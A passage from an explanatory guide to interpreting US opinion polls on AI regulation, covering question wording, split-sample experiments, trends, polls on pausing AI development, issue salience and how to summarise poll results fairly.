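| Poll | Choice | Her answer | Result |
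|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | National policy | 71–29 |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Block state laws for ten years or not | Do not block | 55–18 |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Federal minimum or a standard that states cannot exceed | Federal minimum | 53–34 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Federal or state governments to take the lead | Federal | 52–15 |

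Some evidence suggests that many voters resemble her. In the Common Sense poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Much of the apparent conflict over preemption may therefore come from sponsors asking about different alternatives. But a third of people in the Annenberg survey were not sure who should lead, and preferences like hers do not explain why more people chose a national policy after hearing TechNet's arguments. Firm values also do not explain why some people supported SB 1047 but did not want their representatives to vote for it.

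Neutral wording is hard to achieve, even for a sponsor who tries. The Institute for Family Studies tried to write neutral questions for a survey of almost 6,200 people. Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that 62% of voters nationally thought states should be free to regulate AI. Several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. Toscano and Stone take this as evidence that it was not biased against the industry, but people who strongly dislike AI might think even a neutral survey favours the industry.

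### Isolating the effect of wording

Only a split-sample experiment can isolate the effect of wording. It gives different versions of a question to random halves of one sample. Both halves answer on the same dates and through the same panel, and random assignment makes them alike, apart from chance, in politics, knowledge and everything else that might affect their answers. With 500 people in each half, a difference of more than about six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

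To test the SB 1047 wordings, a pollster could show half of a sample the Institute's question and the other half Bold Decision's. That would measure the combined effect of every difference between them. To measure the effect of the startup claim alone, the pollster would have to change only "small startup companies" to "companies that spend over $100 million training a model". Even then, the experiment would not show whether people whose answers depended on the wording had non-attitudes or were reacting sensibly to a different policy. The pollster would also need to check what respondents knew and offer them a no-opinion option.

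TechNet's November poll appears to include a small experiment of this kind. Of 958 people, 64% agreed that "individual states" should not control AI development for the whole country. Of another 1,020 people, who read "large states like California or Texas" instead, 60% agreed. The drop in agreement could be chance, but the rise in disagreement, from 17% to 23%, is less likely to be. TechNet does not state whether it assigned people at random. If it did not, the two groups may have differed from the start.

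Most published AI polls contain no such experiment, so a reader who finds two polls in conflict has to compare them by hand:

1. Find both toplines and read the full questions, the answer options and the questions that came before them. Note who paid, what they wanted, whom they surveyed and when.
2. Compare each description with the text of the bill, especially whom it covers, what the penalties are and what would happen if it failed.
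3. Express both results as shares of all respondents, and keep "neutral" separate from "not sure".
4. Subtract the lower support figure from the higher one. If the samples represent the same voters, at least that share would support the policy in one poll and not in the other. Combine the two margins of error to see how far chance could change the gap.
5. Try to describe a person with firm views who would give the majority answer in both polls. If that is easy, the polls may be measuring opinions on different policies. If it is hard, non-attitudes become a more likely explanation.
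6. Look for a split-sample experiment. If there isn't one, look for another pollster who used nearly the same wording, as YouGov did with Binder's, to see how much results vary when the question stays the same.

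## Deciding what a poll can support

A researcher might cite a poll to show that people are uneasy about AI, want more regulation, support a particular bill, or will vote on the issue. These claims need different evidence, and a poll showing that people are uneasy may provide no evidence about whether the issue will affect their votes.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People are uneasy about AI | Similar results from several pollsters who use different words |
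| People want more regulation | Similar results again, including from questions that mention a cost |
| People support a particular bill | An accurate description, arguments from both sides, a no-opinion option and a choice of alternatives |
| People will vote on it | High salience, and signs that a candidate's position on AI changes real choices |

### Unease about AI

Different pollsters get similar results when they ask about the pace of AI. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 US adults in September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) and 27% at about the right pace (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In January, Fox News (2026) found that about 60% of voters said "too quickly". An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans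 say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew found 63%, even though respondents could answer "not sure".

These pollsters also found their respondents in different ways. NORC recruits its panel at random, Fox News drew its sample from a national voter file, and YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, so their agreement is unlikely to come from one firm's wording or one kind of sample. Few respondents are likely to have a detailed view of how fast AI should develop, but that matters little here because the claim is only about a general mood.

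The amount of unease is harder to establish. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited. In October, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether people were anxious or hopeful. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 40% were more anxious and 27% more hopeful. Apparently many people who would not call themselves excited about AI are still hopeful about it.

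Answer options can matter as much as wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. When YouGov (2026) asked in the spring about "your own life", only 28% expected negative effects. Quinnipiac's result had hardly changed since March, so the date probably doesn't explain the gap. But YouGov let people answer "neither positive nor negative", which 28% did, and another 12% were not sure. A researcher can safely write that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but not that most expect it to harm them personally.

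### Wanting more regulation

Majorities also favor more regulation across different question wordings. YouGov and Navigator asked whether people wanted more or less regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government had done enough.

| Poll | Result | Same question earlier | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 74% not doing enough | 69% in April 2025 | 13% |
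| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 75% want more | – | 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 68% too little | 65% in February–March 2026 | 1% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 66% want more | 60% in December 2025 | at most 22% |

The majority remains when the question mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters chose careful development over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China in a December 2025 Fox News poll. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because few people like to reject "careful". *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative when the institute compared several policies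 in June.

These results don't establish which rules people want. In YouGov's survey, only 11% of respondents were unsure whether AI needed more regulation, but 30% were unsure about preemption, which 40% opposed and 31% supported. Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. A third picked a new federal agency, 48% picked independent experts, and 17% trusted none of those listed. It is fair to conclude from Navigator's poll that two-thirds of Americans want more regulation, but not that two-thirds want a federal AI regulator.

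A claim can also extend to people the poll did not cover. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) attributes overwhelming support for federal oversight to "the American public", but its polls covered likely voters in eight states and ten House districts.

### What a trend can show

The level of support a poll finds depends on its wording, but a change in support can be informative if the pollster keeps the wording, answer options and sampling method the same. As before, let g be the share of respondents who guess and s the share of guessers who pick "more regulation". If R is support among people with an opinion, the published figure is T = (1 − g)R + gs. If g and s are the same in two polls, the gs term cancels on subtraction, and the change in T is (1 − g) times the change in R. With 30% guessing, Navigator's six-point rise would mean a rise of about nine points among people with an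 opinion (6 ÷ 0.7). This calculation doesn't require knowing how far the wording tilted the guesses.

The share of people who guess, and the share of guessers who pick a given answer, may change between polls. A month of alarming news could lead more guessers to pick "more regulation". If 30% of people guess and the share of guessers who pick it rises from 50% to 70%, the published figure goes up six points without any change among people with an opinion. A trend under fixed wording is therefore good evidence that something has changed the public's answers, but weaker evidence that more people have formed a view.

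Small changes may also be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each of two polls, sampling error could produce a difference of up to about four points. That could explain Annenberg's three-point rise but not Navigator's six-point rise. However, answers to all three repeated questions in the table moved in the same direction, which would be a surprising coincidence if nothing had changed.

Pew has the longest series. Its report compares the 52% who were more concerned than excited in June 2026 with 37% in 2021. However, the topline from Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the 2021 question first described AI as programs that learn human tasks. The wording has been fixed only since December 2022:

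| | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came in the eight months after the release of ChatGPT, between two surveys that Pew conducted entirely online. Overall concern has been flat since then, though among adults under 30 it has kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. The share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71%. These results support well the claim that Americans are more worried about AI than in 2022, but not the claim that they grow more worried every year.

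Other measures of unease have changed differently. Gallup (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

### The pause polls

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing some large AI systems. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they supported such a pause, in a question that cited the signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". 69% supported a pause, 13% opposed it and 18% didn't know.

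That question gave only one side, so YouGov soon ran a split-sample experiment with three versions. Support was 58% with no context, 61% with the case for a pause and 60% with both sides. The framings YouGov tried therefore made little difference. The results of its two surveys differed more, with 69% and then 61% support within two weeks under much the same one-sided framing.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the exercise that month with a more neutral question, which mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Rethink Priorities suggests that its framing may explain the lower figure. But YouGov had found 60% support when its question gave both sides, so the counterargument alone probably doesn't explain the drop. A different panel and a neutral answer option may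 have contributed.

Both pollsters found at least twice as many supporters as opponents, but Rethink Priorities thought the topic was new to most respondents and warned that more work was needed to separate real attitudes from "pseudo-opinions". Steady results across framings don't settle whether the attitudes are real, since people who have never considered a pause may choose it under any framing because it sounds cautious.

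Support has stayed high in newer polls, though none repeats the 2023 question exactly. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% in favour, 16% opposed and 17% unsure in summer 2025. That autumn, Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the 2023 letter, reported that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. Support still varies with the details of the poll. AI Impacts, a research group that collected the early polls, lists one from 2023 by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov in which a "legally enforced" pause had 49% support and 25% opposition. It also lists a YouGov poll in which 80% supported a six-month pause and 19% opposed it, leaving almost nobody unsure.

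In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligent AI. The polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about it almost immediately, and more than two-thirds agreed with it, the news site Common Dreams reported. Most respondents probably knew little about the bill beyond what the pollster told them. The bill also has two parts, and someone might support the ban but not the halt.

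Quinnipiac's poll that month offered four options for the pace of AI development. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who would prefer a slowdown may support a pause when the only alternative is to oppose it. The pause polls are therefore good evidence that most Americans would accept a pause, but they don't show that most would prefer one to a slowdown.

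### When people learn more

One way to deal with low-information respondents is to inform them before asking their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland did this with 1,202 adults from volunteer panels in July and August 2025. Its survey, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, explained what AI does and what worries people about it. It then described a proposal to require tests before anyone could use a new AI program for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against before giving a final answer.

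In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Each supporting argument was found convincing by 77% to 84% of respondents, and each opposing argument by 59% to 69%. At least 53% (84 + 69 − 100) must have found both the most popular supporting argument and the most popular opposing argument convincing. This fits Zaller and Feldman's view that most people hold considerations on both sides, though some respondents may have agreed with whatever they read.

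Most respondents therefore supported testing even after a briefing that covered the case against it at length. The poll cannot show how much the briefing changed people's minds, because no comparison group answered without one. The briefing may have slightly increased support, because it compared AI tests with the tests that new drugs must pass and put the argument in favour first in every pair. Some of the support was also lukewarm. Only 70% rated the proposal above "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured it but found it tolerable at best.

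Reading can also push opinion in one direction. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans for their views before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read explanatory articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of these readers saw anthropomorphic language, which describes AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and the other half read the same content in neutral language. A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks.

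Anthropomorphic language made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, and the evidence on the 13th was inconclusive. Reading the alarming articles made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that tests could make AI safe. It had little effect on their views about who is responsible for harm from AI, and the evidence on whether it changed their views about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive.

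The result on society is firmer than the one on safety tests. The researchers asked different questions about safety tests before and after the reading, so part of the apparent change could come from the questions. They also measured views immediately after the reading. By Zaller and Feldman's account, simply having the articles fresh in mind could change people's answers for a short time. But the experiment suggests that a briefing's content matters more than its style, and that whoever chooses the content has some power over the result.

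An informed survey estimates what people might think if they all read the same briefing, which almost nobody outside the sample has read. If Congress took up mandatory tests, most voters would hear about them from parties, companies and campaigners rather than from a briefing with five arguments on each side. The 79% is evidence that support can withstand counterarguments, but it is not an estimate of how many Americans favour the proposal today.

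### Voting on AI

Someone can sincerely want AI regulated and never think about it when voting. Pollsters therefore need a separate question to measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, about the same as for crime and taxes. By comparison, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. Even if everyone in the 21% wanted more regulation, about two-thirds of the people who want it would have left AI out of their five.

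Questions about concern are a poor measure of how much people think about AI, because those who express concern when a pollster asks may not have it on their minds at other times. In spring 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race. But when Rethink Priorities asked that April how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, 72% said a little or not at all.

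Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Knowing where the parties stand is one of the main things that keep people's opinions stable, and many voters have no party they trust to follow on AI.

Advocates often skip these steps and ask about votes directly. A memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". That wording gives respondents a reason to choose the candidate without requiring them to give up anything they care about.

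In a better test for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone described a Democratic or Republican candidate in the respondent's district who supported one of three AI policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data-centre power plants. Each respondent saw one random combination of party and policy and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state laws hurt Republican candidates in strongly Republican states, but not in other states.

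Toscano and Stone advise readers to take what people say about changing their votes "with a grain of salt", but argue that random assignment still allows a fair comparison between positions. The experiment can therefore show that voters react better to liability than to preemption, but it can't show how many votes either would change, because respondents learned about only one position, while real candidates also have positions on inflation and health care. Toscano and Stone nevertheless conclude that Americans will vote for candidates who want to penalise AI companies, which is a stronger claim than their own warning supports.

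A more realistic experiment would ask people to choose between two candidates whose positions on several issues, including AI, are randomly assigned. This would test whether AI still affects people's choices when they must also weigh issues that voters rank higher, though it would only measure hypothetical votes.

### Writing up a poll

Suppose an advocate summarises Verasight's poll like this:

> Two-thirds of Americans demand a pause on AI, and they will vote for candidates who deliver it.

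"Demand" overstates an answer to a question that the pollster raised, "a pause on AI" leaves out which systems and for how long, and the poll did not measure votes. A fair version takes more space:

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 and published the results itself. It told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause, until regulation was stronger, on AI systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks". It gave no argument against a pause. Of those surveyed, 67% supported the idea, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. In other US polls since 2023, support for various kinds of pause has ranged from about half to 80%. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that also offered a slowdown as an option, 30% chose to stop development.

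If an advocacy group had paid for the poll, its name and its position would belong in the first sentence. A writer with room for only one sentence can still keep the most important details:

> In a 2025 Verasight survey that gave no opposing argument, 67% of US adults supported a temporary pause on advanced AI and 17% were unsure.
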